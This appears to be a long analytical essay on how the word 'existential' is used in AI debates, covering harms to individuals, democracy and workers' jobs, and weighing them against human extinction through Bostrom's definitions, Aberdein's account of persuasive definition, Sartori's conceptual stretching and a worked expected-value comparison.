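Scholars had asked "to whom?" about the end of the world before Whittaker asked it about AI. In *Worlding beyond ‘the’ ‘end’ of ‘the world’*, Mitchell and Chaudhury (2020) ask of the popular and academic literature on human extinction and global catastrophe, "whose world, exactly, is expected to end?" Their subtitle contrasts "white apocalyptic visions" with the futures imagined by Black and Indigenous people and other people of colour. On this view, some peoples' worlds have already ended, through conquest, enslavement or the loss of their land.

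Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods make a similar criticism of Bostrom in *Endgame Philosophy*. Bostrom dates human-made existential risk from 1945, when nuclear weapons first gave people the means to destroy humanity. Schuster and Woods counter with Kyle Powys Whyte's view that treating the present as unprecedented makes earlier genocides seem distant and undervalues what Indigenous communities know about surviving them. Whyte says many of those communities regard themselves as already living after an apocalypse.

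Schuster and Woods also object to a graph in Bostrom's 2013 paper that shows world population rising through the twentieth century. In the caption, he observes that the Spanish flu, two world wars and the Holocaust "scarcely register". Schuster and Woods accept that he is not denying anyone's suffering. But they argue that his definition already took the species as its unit, so a graph of total population could only confirm it. They are right that the graph is not independent evidence for his threshold, though it does illustrate what the threshold leaves out.

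Bostrom had complained in the same paper that a search of the Scopus database returned 900 papers on dung beetles and fewer than 50 on human extinction. When Schuster and Woods repeated the search in March 2020, they found 2,103 papers on dung beetles, 100 on human extinction, and 7,166 on genocide. Many scholars had studied genocide, and writers on existential risk were ignoring them. The safety camp could draw on this research without changing its definition of "existential". Schuster and Woods note that most scholars of existential risk had already moved towards the broader category of "global catastrophic risks", which doesn't require showing that a disaster would be final.

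A defender of the definition would say that "world" has two meanings here. A people can lose its land, language and institutions and still have descendants who remember them and rebuild, whereas human extinction leaves no descendants. Whyte's communities suffered enormous losses but survived. Some peoples, however, left nobody to speak for them. Bostrom did consider such losses, and his own example of a local, terminal harm is the annihilation of several Native American nations, but he ranks them below existential harms.

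Other writers have made the same complaint. *Whose Apocalypse?* calls popular stories about the end of the world a form of "white property" because they claim the imagery of the world's end for Western fantasies. In *The End of the World, for Whom?*, a climate campaigner writes that their family and colleagues grew up out of "shattered post-apocalyptic worlds". None of this work is mainly about AI, and it concerns the fate of whole peoples. It therefore gives more support to calling harms to groups existential than to Harris's first two examples, each of which is about one person.

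### A threat to being human

Nir Eisikovits, a philosopher at the University of Massachusetts Boston, also gave the word a new meaning in 2023, but a very different one. In Scientific American's *AI Is an Existential Threat—Just Not the Way You Think*, he warns that AI may wear away abilities and experiences that people consider essential to being human, a danger he describes as "existential in the philosophical rather than apocalyptic sense".

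His main example is judgment, which people use every day to decide whom to hire, who should get a loan and what to watch. As they leave more of these decisions to algorithms, they get less practice and become worse at making them. He adds that recommendation systems reduce the role of chance in people's lives, and that chatbots may end writing assignments, which teachers use to teach critical thinking. He writes that the species would survive all this, but its way of existing would be poorer.

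Eisikovits doesn't support Harris's list. He agrees that policymakers should deal with deepfakes and biased loan decisions, but calls them "hardly cataclysmic". On his account, being refused a loan by a biased algorithm is an ordinary injustice, while a loan officer who no longer knows how to assess applicants has lost something existential. Buolamwini would reverse those labels. She shares his worry about skills but does not call their loss x-risk. The Markup's *Unmasking AI and the Fight for Algorithmic Justice* (2023) quotes her asking how people will build "professional callouses" if AI takes over beginners' work.

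Safety researchers could fit Eisikovits's argument into their definition of existential risk more easily than Whittaker's. Bostrom's definition already includes some futures that people survive, and his 2002 paper calls one group of these "whimpers", after the T. S. Eliot line that also ends Eisikovits's essay. A loss of judgment could qualify as an existential risk in this technical sense if it were drastic, universal and irreversible, but Eisikovits offers no evidence that it would be. People who stop making a kind of decision can usually start again, and a school can bring back handwritten essays. Eisikovits also dismissed extinction scenarios because, he said, AI could only carry out specific tasks. That description of 2023 systems is now out of date, but his argument about judgment doesn't depend on it. If anything, more capable systems give people more decisions to hand over.

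### Claiming the word or refusing it

Other critics rejected the word. In August 2023, Alex Hanna, research director at the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the linguist Emily Bender published *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* in Scientific American. They dismiss "existential risk" as "fearmongering terminology" that corporate laboratories use to misdirect regulators. Their list of harms includes wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in health care and misinformation. It largely overlaps with Harris's four questions, but they never call any of the harms they list existential.

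Bender and Hanna's refusal to use the word fits their broader objection to exaggeration about AI. They compare language models to "enormous Magic 8 Balls" and deny that the systems understand anything. They think warnings that AI might end the world serve as advertising, because they make the product sound powerful. If they called a wrongful arrest existential, they would be using the language of the marketing they want to discredit. Plain names are also more practical, since labour inspectors already know what wage theft is.

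Bender and Hanna's argument depends on showing that extinction is a fantasy. A reader who thinks extinction is even slightly likely can accept every harm on their list and still consider extinction more important. The safety camp can also reply that Bostrom was using the term 20 years before ChatGPT, when there was no such product to sell, and that AI systems might do great damage whether or not they understand anything.

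Whittaker and Buolamwini were mostly addressing journalists, politicians and the public, in a year when "existential" was already the word for the dangers that leaders took most seriously. By asking whose existence is at stake, they could demand a share of that attention without having to prove that an AI takeover was impossible. Both doubted that a takeover would happen, but their arguments don't depend on this. However, listeners who know the technical sense of "existential" will think they are overstating their case, especially when the harm is a refused loan.

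Some critics have continued to reject the word "existential" since the speech. The AI Now Institute's *The AI Debate Is Happening in a Cocoon*, written after the summit, associates existential risks with science-fiction films and refers instead to "economic and physical threats". *What's Really Artificial About AI is AI Itself*, Jaffe's 2025 article on Bender and Hanna's book *The AI Con*, extends the objection to the phrase "artificial intelligence", which its opening quotation dismisses as "a marketing term".

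In *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (2024), the bioethicists Jecker, Atuire and colleagues are more conciliatory. They use "existential" in Bostrom's sense and call bias, misinformation and lost creative work "non-existential threats" that are "hardly inconsequential". They think doomsday warnings sell "too well" and make everything else seem trivial. Accepting Bostrom's usage lets them argue about fairness without disputing definitions, but it also accepts the ranking of harms that the word implies to most listeners.

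Margaret Mitchell, by contrast, wanted to keep the word "existential". She shares some of Bender and Hanna's suspicion and, according to TIME's *Margaret Mitchell*, thinks talk of the end of the world helps the companies promoting AI. But she told the WIRED panel that her father had been an existentialist and that she was "pretty sad" to see privileged white men claim the term. She argued that AI drones were already causing deaths, and that these deaths are on the path to any larger catastrophe, so existential risk exists "now". Bostrom, however, worries about disasters that people cannot learn to prevent by experiencing smaller ones, and deaths from drones might give little warning of a system that escapes control.

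That week, five weeks after Harris's speech, Mitchell (2023) published a proposal for joining the two senses. In *The Pillars of a Rights-Based Approach to AI Development*, she asks governments to protect a "right to existence". Both the annihilation of humanity and the death of one patient after an AI misdiagnosis would violate it. Developers would have to document how they had protected this and other rights, such as the rights to freedom and equal opportunity.

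Mitchell's test is stricter than Harris's or Buolamwini's because it requires a threat to someone's life. She places imprisonment under the right to freedom and lost work under equal opportunity. The imprisoned young father in Harris's speech would therefore have a claim under the right to freedom, and the senior who lost his healthcare plan could invoke the right to existence only if losing it put his life in danger.

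## How did the word come to cover democracy and jobs?

Harris's fourth question was about a democracy, and an actors' union had already called AI an existential threat to its members' livelihoods. A democracy or a profession can end while everyone in it is still alive. So if AI really could end either one, the ordinary political sense of "existential threat" fits it better than it fits a single patient or prisoner.

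### Could AI disinformation end a democracy?

Harris did not explain how people who cannot tell fact from fiction would bring down a democracy. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, gave one answer in 2024, at a committee session on bills about AI in elections. He feared that fakes could become so common that voters would stop trusting election results. If that happened, he said, "woe is our democracy", as quoted by Roll Call. Elections only work if the losers accept the count and leave office, and they have less reason to do so if their supporters think everything they see is fake. Truthdig's *Senate Panel Advances Bills to Combat AI in Elections* quotes another warning from the session, that democracy "may never recover" if people can no longer tell true from false. That comes close to Bostrom's test of permanence, though the permanent loss would be of a form of government.

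Other senators chose different words for much the same fear. Richard Blumenthal told a hearing on election deepfakes in April 2024 that there was "a clear and present danger to our democracy", according to Stars and Stripes (2024). That September, in a speech printed in the Congressional Record (2024), Amy Klobuchar called fake videos and robocalls a "dangerous" threat. In a March 2026 release, Senator Mark Warner's office (2026) called manipulated media a "significant risk" to democratic institutions. Harris's "existential" was the strongest of these terms and the only one that implies democracy might not survive.

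Some researchers share Harris's worry about democracy but don't call the danger existential. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argue that extinction by a rogue AI is too unlikely to be a global priority. They think manipulative AI systems could cause breakdowns in society and democracy, which "may not be existential, but they are certainly bad enough". This doesn't contradict Harris, because they mean existential for humanity and she said "for democracy".

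The Stars and Stripes column compares AI fakes with the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. The attack is mixed evidence of how likely the danger is. Many of the attackers believed a false story about an election and tried to stop a transfer of power, which supports Harris, but the story spread without deepfakes and the transfer took place. Klobuchar similarly conceded in her speech that the case which perhaps first brought the problem to national attention "wasn't actually created by AI".

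Research on the 2024 elections suggests the same. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, examined 78 uses of AI in that year's elections around the world, which WIRED had collected. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), they found no intent to deceive in half of them. Some candidates, for example, used AI to translate their own speeches. The deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI, by means such as ordinary video editing. The collection can't include fakes that nobody noticed, and it doesn't measure whether people stopped believing genuine evidence, which was Schumer's fear. Still, it shows little sign of the "flood" that Harris described.

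Some of the fakes are published openly. Warner noted in his release that the National Republican Senatorial Committee, a national party body, had just put out AI-generated videos of a sitting senator and a Senate candidate.

Experiments on persuasion give more cause for concern. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, had about 2,300 Americans talk to a chatbot before the 2024 presidential election. The researchers told the chatbot to argue for either Harris or Donald Trump. Likely Trump voters who talked to the pro-Harris version moved 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect earlier studies had found for campaign advertisements. The pro-Trump version moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, the shifts were around 10 points.

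In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) looked for the causes of such effects through experiments with nearly 77,000 people in Britain, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive. Both methods worked mostly by getting the model to make more factual claims in the conversation, but they also tended to make its claims less accurate. Of the findings in this research, that loss of accuracy is the closest to the confusion of fact and fiction that Harris had in mind.

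A shift of a few points could decide a close election if enough voters chose to talk politics with a partisan chatbot. The volunteers in these studies had agreed to a conversation, and most voters have not. But even a stolen or manipulated election doesn't end a democracy if voters can remove the winner at the next one. For Harris's claim to be literally true, AI would also have to help someone stay in power against the voters' wishes, or destroy so much trust in vote counting that no result would be accepted. Neither study tested that. They support calling AI a threat to fair elections, but the claim that it threatens democracy's existence still depends on a political argument about what happens after the election.

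### Who first called lost work existential?

Harris's examples included nobody who had lost a job to AI. SAG-AFTRA, the union of American screen actors and broadcasters, had already applied the word "existential" to jobs in July 2023, when its members went on strike against the film and television studios. The union wanted to stop studios from copying a performer's face or voice and using the copy without consent or payment.

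Essence reported that SAG-AFTRA's chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, used the word at the press conference announcing the strike. He used it again in the union's magazine, in *A Letter from the National Executive Director* (SAG-AFTRA, 2023), in a Labor Day message (Crabtree-Ireland, 2023), and in a later statement on a Senate working group led by Schumer. Carter (2023), in *SAG-AFTRA*, quotes it from a letter to members about video games. The thing under threat is different in each case.

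| Occasion | Source | What the threat is "existential" to | Referent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strike announcement, July 2023 | Essence | "their livelihoods" | Actors, as people who need an income |
| Union magazine, summer 2023 | SAG-AFTRA | "whether acting can be a viable career path" | An occupation |
| Labor Day, September 2023 | Crabtree-Ireland | "the profession of acting" | An occupation |
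| Letter on video games, September 2023 | Carter | "member work" | The jobs of one union's members |
| Schumer's working group | Crabtree-Ireland | "our livelihood and art" | Actors' income, and an art form |

The cause differs too, since it is AI in the press conference and the letter on video games, but everything the union was striking over in the magazine and on Labor Day. SAG-AFTRA's *An Important TV/Theatrical/Streaming Strike Update* ties "the very survival of our profession" to a list that starts with pay that keeps up with inflation and a share of revenue. Streaming had cut the fees actors earn when their work is shown again, so the profession would have been in some trouble even without generative AI.

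The phrase "viable career path" is the most precise of the five, and it sets a lower threshold than extinction. Acting could survive as a hobby, or as a living for a few stars, without being a viable career. This is the looser political sense of the word, in which Biden had called Trump a threat to America. The statement about Schumer's group is looser still, because it also calls AI an "opportunity" for the same people.

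The Authors Guild (2023) took up the language a week after the strike began, backing the actors against "these existential threats" and linking their fight to the future of "the creative professions". *The existential threat AI poses to the Screen Actors Guild*, published later by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, applied the word to the union as well as its members. The institute pointed out that the union's new contract protected actors from studios that copied their likenesses, but didn't stop studios from inventing performers who resembled nobody in particular. Even among actors, the threat is not existential to everybody. Bit-part players and background extras could lose their work altogether, but stars might be safe, since audiences pay to see them.

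British and international unions rejected the word that autumn. Two days before Harris spoke, more than 100 organizations and experts published an open letter to Sunak, which the Trades Union Congress (TUC) coordinated with two campaign groups. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) reproduces much of the text. The signatories put "existential risks" in quotation marks and described them as remote and speculative. They wanted the summit to address harms "in the here and now", and their first example was "being fired from your job by algorithm".

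That complaint differs from the actors'. When software dismisses a warehouse worker, the worker loses an income, perhaps without a fair hearing, but somebody else will do the job and the occupation is not in danger. The letter also says artists "are being squeezed out", which is closer to what the actors feared, but it doesn't call that existential either.

### From a profession to the working class

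One of the signatories was the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions. Two years later, in the autumn of 2025, its own literature used the word without quotation marks. When it launched a set of principles on AI, it quoted Lorena Gonzalez, who leads its California federation: "Unregulated AI poses an existential threat to workers, the public and humanity." "Existential" can hardly mean the same thing for workers as it does for humanity. Humanity could die out, but workers as a group would cease to exist only if nobody needed to work or nobody would hire them.

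The AFL-CIO's *Labor Leaders Call on State Governments to Protect Workers from AI*, from February 2026, applied the word to workers rather than to the public or humanity, citing "the existential risks that AI poses to workers". The risks it listed were that AI might eliminate jobs or make them worse, endanger workers' safety and privacy, and infringe their civil and labour rights. Of these, only eliminating jobs could end anything. The remedies were ordinary political measures, including a Californian bill to stop software from firing people without human oversight, which the governor had vetoed the year before.

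Most union leaders have made strong claims without using the word "existential". Sean O'Brien, president of the Teamsters, came closest when he told a Senate subcommittee that unregulated driverless trucks threatened "the existence of good jobs in the trucking industry" (O'Brien, 2025, *Testimony of Sean M. O'Brien*). The "good" jobs he was defending had union wages and benefits, and they could disappear while low-paid driving jobs remained. Mills Rodrigo (2025), in *How Major Labor Unions are Positioning on AI*, surveyed union positions and found that unions generally accepted that AI could be useful and wanted guardrails and a say in how employers use it.

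In April 2026, AFL-CIO president Liz Shuler called unregulated AI "the single biggest threat to working people of our lifetime", according to National Press Club's *AFL-CIO's Shuler says AI will be labor's next big battleground*. She was ranking AI above other dangers, such as trade deals, without saying whether working people would survive it as a class. Twelve days earlier, she had appeared with Bernie Sanders and several other union presidents. In Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows* (2026), she calls the race to advance AI "reckless and dangerous", and Sanders accuses billionaires of wanting to replace human workers. Shapero's *Bernie Sanders, labor leaders warn of AI risks for workers* quotes Shawn Fain of the United Auto Workers on "killing millions of jobs" and on dignity. None of them calls lost work existential in either report.

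Sanders does not use "existential" for job losses because he reserves it for a different threat. In his Fox News article, *Artificial intelligence is coming for the working class. We must fight back*, he says that AI and robots could be "a nightmare" for the working class. He asks how people without an income would feed their families, and who would pay into Social Security and Medicare if employers no longer had workers. He uses "existential threat" only at the end, for machines that are smarter than people and act outside human control. A 2026 Senate speech published on GovInfo, the federal document archive, makes the same distinction. It first discusses mass job losses and damage to democratic institutions, then separately describes an "existential threat to the human race". This usage lets a politician express serious alarm about jobs while keeping roughly Bostrom's meaning of "existential".

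Randi Weingarten of the American Federation of Teachers, whose members stand to lose work to AI, has also talked about more than jobs, warning of the same danger as the safety camp. According to the union, she argued at the event with Sanders that the issue was whether "the human being" or a robot would be in charge of society. VitalLaw's *AFT president says 'AI safety must be the priority'* quotes her as saying that warnings about rogue AI extinguishing humanity are "no longer the stuff of science fiction".

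"The working class" is also hard to define here because AI affects its members differently. Sanders wants to halt the construction of new data centres until Congress passes safeguards. Hsu (2026), in *Labor unions nationwide are navigating the explosive growth of AI*, reported for NPR that the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers asked its 900,000 members to lobby against any such moratorium. Data centres give electricians, plumbers and pipe fitters plenty of work, and a union official told her that its contracts run years ahead. The computers in those data centres may replace clerks who belong to other unions. Arria (2026), in *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI*, describes rank-and-file workers pushing back against leaders who embrace the technology.

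There is more agreement on control over decisions at work. Hsu cites an AFL-CIO survey of 1,200 workers, in which 95% wanted people rather than AI to make decisions about hiring, firing and pay. Nurses have protested against software that calculates how many hours of care a patient needs. They objected to bad staffing decisions and the danger to patients, and the survival of nursing as an occupation was not in question.

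### What happens to the people when an occupation ends

An occupation can disappear without ruining the people in it, or at least their successors. In the 1920s, telephone operator was one of the most common jobs for young American women, until the telephone company installed mechanical switching and most of the work vanished. In *Answering the Call of Automation* (2024), James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross compared cities that switched over at different times. They found that the next generation of young women got jobs at about the same rate as before, in other office work and in restaurants. Ten years later, women who had already been operators were more likely to be in lower-paid work or not working at all.

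Those operators suffered a loss when their occupation ended, though most of them recovered to some extent. On Bostrom's grid, a local harm that is terminal for an occupation may be endurable for most of its members. Using "existential" obscures this difference when a speaker treats a threat to "the profession of acting" and a threat to actors' "livelihoods" as one claim.

The employment evidence so far concerns who gets into occupations exposed to AI. Sanders cites *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a Stanford paper by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, for a 16% fall in employment among younger workers in exposed jobs such as programming and customer service. The paper uses a large payroll company's records and looks mainly at people aged 22 to 25. The 16% is a fall relative to young people in less exposed jobs, so it doesn't mean that 16% of those in the most exposed jobs had been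 sacked. In the paper's August 2026 update, the gap had grown to 19%. If employment in the comparison group had risen by 10%, a 19% gap would mean a fall of about 11% in the most exposed jobs.

The update's title begins "No Widespread Displacement", which is far from the end of work. Both findings can be true, because employers can stop hiring beginners while keeping experienced staff. Few people then lose a job, and the damage falls on those who never get one. The payroll records also can't show what happened to the beginners who weren't hired. Some will have found other work, as the young women of the 1930s did, but others will not.

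Unemployment data are also reassuring for now. In *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025), the Budget Lab at Yale compared changes in Americans' occupations since ChatGPT's release with those that followed the spread of computers and the internet. It found no discernible disruption, and no sign that unemployed people were increasingly coming from occupations exposed to AI. That analysis is a year old, and AI systems have improved a great deal since. National averages can also miss a sharp fall in jobs in one small profession, such as background acting.

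Even so, hiring fewer beginners could eventually end an occupation. If studios stopped hiring extras and young bit-part players, today's established actors might keep working until they retired, with nobody trained to follow them. In his magazine letter, Crabtree-Ireland worried about acting as a career "for this generation of performers and the next", and the Stanford gap is the kind of evidence that would worry him most. Showing that any occupation was disappearing this way would take many more years of data.

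Forecasts predict larger job losses than the data show so far. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AFL-CIO President Calls AI 'Single Biggest Threat to Working People'* (2026), Shuler cited a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could displace about 7% of American workers over ten years. That would cause a great deal of hardship, but 13 in 14 workers would not be displaced, and some of the others would find new jobs. Sanders prefers a prediction by Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, that most white-collar work will be fully automated within 12 to 18 months. Suleyman said this in February 2026, so it can be checked by about August 2027. He sells the technology, which is a reason for caution about his dates.

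Sanders makes a more serious argument when he quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who calls AI "a general labor substitute for humans". Mechanical switching replaced telephone operators but could not do the office jobs that young women took instead. If Amodei is right, AI could also do whatever job a displaced worker turned to next, and losing an occupation would start to mean losing the means to live. People might still live well if governments shared out the income from the machines, and Sanders wants governments to guarantee everyone housing and health care. But workers, as a class of people who live by selling their labour, would no longer exist, so "existential threat to workers" would be literally true.

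## Can a harm to one person be existential?

A harm can be existential for one person if "existential" means that it kills them or permanently takes away the life they wanted. Some of Harris's examples may be literally existential in this relative sense, but that doesn't make any of them comparable in scale to human extinction.

### What "for him" means

Suppose the senior in Harris's first question dies because he can't pay for treatment. It is no exaggeration to call his death existential for him, because from his own standpoint he has lost almost as much as he would have lost in human extinction. In an extinction, he would also have lost his children and whatever he hoped would outlast him.

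People who survive can also suffer a terminal harm, since Bostrom's test depends on the sort of life the victim hoped for. A violinist who loses a finger may lose the life she aspired to, while an accountant with the same injury would probably adapt. The loss must be irreversible, so someone who returns to her old life after two terrible years has suffered an endurable harm by this test.

"Existential for him" describes a loss as a proportion of what the person had. A man who loses his only hundred dollars and a bank that loses its only hundred billion have both lost everything they had, but the bank's loss is much larger. Extinction would be existential in this relative sense for each of about eight billion people, not counting the future generations in Parfit's comparison. Adopting the relative reading therefore gives no reason to fear extinction less.

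The two senses of the word are easy to confuse. Someone might argue that existential threats should come before everything else, that a cancelled healthcare plan is an existential threat to this man, and that his plan should therefore come before everything else. The conclusion doesn't follow, because people who accept the first premise are usually thinking of threats to humanity, while the second premise is only about the man. Harris said instead that the additional threats "also demand our action", a much weaker claim that her examples can support.

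The relative reading also covers far more than AI. In its criticism of Bostrom's grid, IEET points out that ageing is global and terminal, although it doesn't end humanity's lineage. If every death is existential for the person who dies, then everyone is certain to suffer an existential harm, and heart disease or a car crash may bring it sooner. That is a good reason to prevent a death caused by a faulty algorithm, but it applies equally to any other death.

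### Six cases on Bostrom's grid

The table below applies the definitions in Bostrom's 2002 paper to Harris's four cases, a bioweapon that kills millions of people, and human extinction. Bostrom didn't discuss Harris's cases, so classifying them is a matter of judgment.

| Case | Whose loss | Scope | Endurable if | Terminal if |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A senior loses his healthcare plan | The patient | Personal | He regains cover in time | He dies or is permanently disabled for lack of treatment |
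| An abuser threatens a woman with deepfakes | The woman | Personal | She gets free of him and recovers | He kills her, or she never regains the life she wanted |
| A father goes to prison wrongfully | The father and his family | Personal | A court frees him and he can rebuild his life | He dies in prison or never gets out |
| People cannot tell fact from fiction | A democracy | Local | Voters can still remove the government later | Elections never again decide who governs |
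| A bioweapon kills millions | Humanity | Global | The survivors can rebuild | Humanity dies out or never recovers |
| Human extinction | Humanity | Global | Never | Always |

All four of Harris's cases could go in either column, because she didn't say how any of them ends. They are serious in both columns, but "existential" in the relative sense is accurate only in the last column. Her third case is the hardest to place because she asked about the prisoner's family, which can lose its income and home while he is in prison and still survive as a family.

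The bioweapon would be terminal for millions of people but probably endurable for humanity. Classified by its effect on humanity, the attack would share a column with a patient losing a healthcare plan and getting it back on appeal, even though that loss may kill nobody. The columns show only whether the thing at stake survives, so they don't show which of two events is worse when the things at stake differ in size.

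Only the fourth of Harris's cases could plausibly become existential in the technical sense without a further disaster. If AI helped rulers abolish democracy everywhere and for good, people would live under permanent global totalitarianism, a standard example of an existential catastrophe that humanity survives. The collapse of one country's democracy would fall far short of that.

### Is the wider use a persuasive definition?

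The American philosopher Charles Stevenson used the term "persuasive definitions" for arguments that depend on applying a powerful word to something new. Aberdein (1998), in *Persuasive Definition*, quotes his description of a move that gives "a new conceptual meaning to a familiar word without substantially changing its emotive meaning". Aberdein's example of the crudest kind comes from a novel by Aldous Huxley, in which a character mocks the brewers' trade papers for praising "true temperance". The phrase still sounds virtuous, but the papers use it to mean a bottle of claret with each meal and three double whiskies after dinner.

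*Definition (4): Persuasive Definition* quotes Stevenson's view that people make persuasive definitions, sometimes unconsciously, to bring about "a redirection of people's attitudes". This fairly describes Harris's four questions. Listeners associated "existential" with the end of humanity, and she applied it to a cancelled healthcare plan and a false face match so that governments would take them more seriously.

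A persuasive definition can be respectable. Aberdein gives the example of Gandhi, who defined victory as an outcome in which the defeated side does not hate the victor. Few people would call this a trick, because it makes them think about what a victory is for.

Aberdein looks for a test that separates Gandhi from the brewers. He first considers one by the philosopher Keith Burgess-Jackson, who would let a speaker redefine a word to settle borderline cases, but not to move a case from clearly outside the word's range to clearly inside it. Aberdein thinks this test is too easy to satisfy, because anyone with a theory can make the word's meaning disputed and then present the case they want as a borderline one. The same could happen with "existential", since the wider use has helped to make its meaning disputed.

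Aberdein's own test concerns what the listener understands. The speaker must make clear that the definition depends on a theory and give a reason for attaching the new meaning to the old word instead of inventing a new word. He asks for more justification when the rest of an argument depends on a remark than when the remark only redirects people's attention.

Harris's questions mostly pass Aberdein's test. She had just explained the usual meaning of "existential", so nobody at the embassy could have thought she was describing a threat to the species. But she began her next sentence, which defined AI safety, with "Accordingly". That makes the questions part of an argument, so under the test she needed to give her audience a fuller reason for using the word. The reason she implied is that the victim's loss may be as complete as any loss can be. This works if the senior dies, but it is less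 convincing if he gets his healthcare plan back.

A critic who wants to avoid the problem can invent a word, as Buolamwini did with "excoded". A new word misleads nobody, but it has none of the alarm of "existential", so it is much less useful in a fifteen-minute speech.

### Conceptual stretching

Giovanni Sartori, an Italian political scientist, made a different complaint about words applied too widely. In the 1960s his colleagues were comparing more and more countries, and they let old terms become vague so that they would fit new cases. Sartori (1970), in *Concept Misformation in Comparative Politics*, called this "conceptual stretching" and warned that it lets scholars cover more only by "saying less", and saying it less precisely.

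Sartori's explanation relies on a distinction from logic between a word's extension, the set of things it applies to, and its intension, the properties a thing must have to qualify. A scholar can properly widen a term by removing one required property and keeping the others exact. Sartori borrows an example from the sociologist Neil Smelser, who moved from "civil service" to "administration" and then to "staff". A society without a formal state may well have staff even though it has no civil service. Stretching, by contrast, adds new cases while blurring the properties, so that nobody can tell what the cases have in common.

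By this standard, "existential" can properly be widened by dropping one part of Bostrom's definition, which requires a threat to be final and to concern humanity. Without the second requirement, an existential threat is anything that would end or permanently cripple what it strikes, whether a person, a people, a company or a language. This meaning is still precise, and Bostrom's word for it in 2002 was "terminal". It would cover a lack of treatment that kills a patient.

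The word becomes broader when speakers also drop the requirement that the harm be final. If a false arrest that ends after 11 hours and a refused loan are both existential, the cases share only that they are serious and that AI played a part. Listeners will still associate the word with something coming to an end.

Sartori also tests a term by asking what it excludes. He complained that one school of political scientists analysed all of politics in terms of "groups" without explaining what was not a group. Harris gave no example of an AI harm that is serious but not existential, though she could easily have done so. Plenty of people lose a few weeks to an automated mistake and then get it corrected. Margaret Mitchell's narrower "right to existence" would pass this test.

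*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) notes that Buolamwini's book moves between lethal weapons, the deaths of individuals and structural violence without clearly separating them. But it also notes that safety researchers can be careless with the word too. According to the paper, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio appears to use "catastrophic risk", "extreme risk" and "existential threat" as synonyms, and Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* never defines "existential risk".

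Swoboda and colleagues propose reserving "existential risk" mainly for human extinction, because that is what most people in the debate are discussing. Their definition is easier to apply than Bostrom's, since extinction is less ambiguous than the loss of humanity's potential. It is also narrower, since a permanent global dictatorship would no longer qualify.

### The technical sense was a choice too

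A defender of the wider use can reply that Bostrom also redefined the word. In Stevenson's account, persuasive definitions usually make a term more precise "within the boundaries of its customary vagueness". That fits Bostrom better than Harris, because "existential threat" was already an alarming phrase in politics when he gave "existential risk" an exact meaning and reserved it for one box on his grid.

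Bostrom's choice of threshold also affects priorities. His 2013 paper recommends a rule called "maxipok", which tells people who want to do the most good to maximize the probability of an outcome without an existential catastrophe. Anyone who follows the rule will weigh a genocide mainly by whether it makes such a catastrophe more likely, which helps to explain why *Endgame Philosophy* objects to his threshold.

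The reply is right that the technical sense is a human invention, and Bostrom has no authority to correct a vice president or an actors' union. But he does well by Aberdein's test because he published his definition, showed what it excluded and gave a reason for having the category.

His priorities depend on how much future lives count and on what people can do to protect them, so they don't depend on the word "existential" either. In the 2002 diagram, the box for existential risks contains only an X. If he had called them "X risks" instead, his argument for preventing them would have been no better or worse.

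### A comparison with invented figures

People often compare dangers by multiplying the probability of each by its size. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, lists this product as one of four meanings of "risk", using a medical chatbot as an example. If the chatbot has a 1% chance of giving bad advice and the average liability claim costs $500,000, the risk is $5,000 per consultation.

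The same method can compare a present harm with extinction. Suppose a government can fund only one of two programmes. One would prevent an AI harm otherwise certain to kill a million people, and the other would remove a small chance of human extinction. The million deaths and the discounts in the table are invented. The table rounds the world's population to eight billion and uses Bostrom's cautious estimate of 10¹⁶ future lives. The last column gives the chance of extinction that the second programme must remove to do as much good, in expected lives, as the first.

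| Who counts, and how much | What the million people suffer | Break-even chance of extinction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only people alive now | Death | 1 in 8,000 |
| Only people alive now | A loss one-tenth as bad as death | 1 in 80,000 |
| Future people at one-thousandth of the weight | Death | About 1 in 10 million |
| Future people at full weight | Death | About 1 in 10 billion |

The first row is a million divided by eight billion, or one in 8,000. The last two rows use the same division with future lives added. A reader who gives future people full weight will choose the extinction programme at a probability more than a million times smaller than one who gives them no weight would require, even if they agree about every fact concerning AI.

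The probability in the table is the amount of risk that the programme removes, which may be much less than the whole risk. Suppose the chance of extinction is 10%, another invented figure, and the programme lowers it to 9.99%, removing one chance in 10,000. Counting only people alive now, this is worth 800,000 lives, so preventing the certain harm is slightly better. If the programme lowered the risk to 9.9%, it would be worth eight million lives and would be much better than preventing the certain harm. Someone can therefore believe extinction is quite likely and still have good reason to spend the money elsewhere, if nobody knows how to reduce the risk.

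These probabilities are also very hard to estimate. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, recalls the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. NASA's managers said they aimed for a one in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers thought the real figure was about one in 100. If people who worked on the same machine could differ by a factor of a thousand, estimates of extinction from AI could easily be wrong by enough to change the choice between the two programmes.

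Price, a philosopher at Cambridge, argues that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He suggests a very rough ceiling on an acceptable risk to the species: the risk of a serious accident on a commercial flight, which he puts at about one in 10 million. This rule helps identify which dangers to take seriously, but it doesn't by itself determine how much a government should spend on each. Price thinks people should care about both the short-term and long-term risks of AI.

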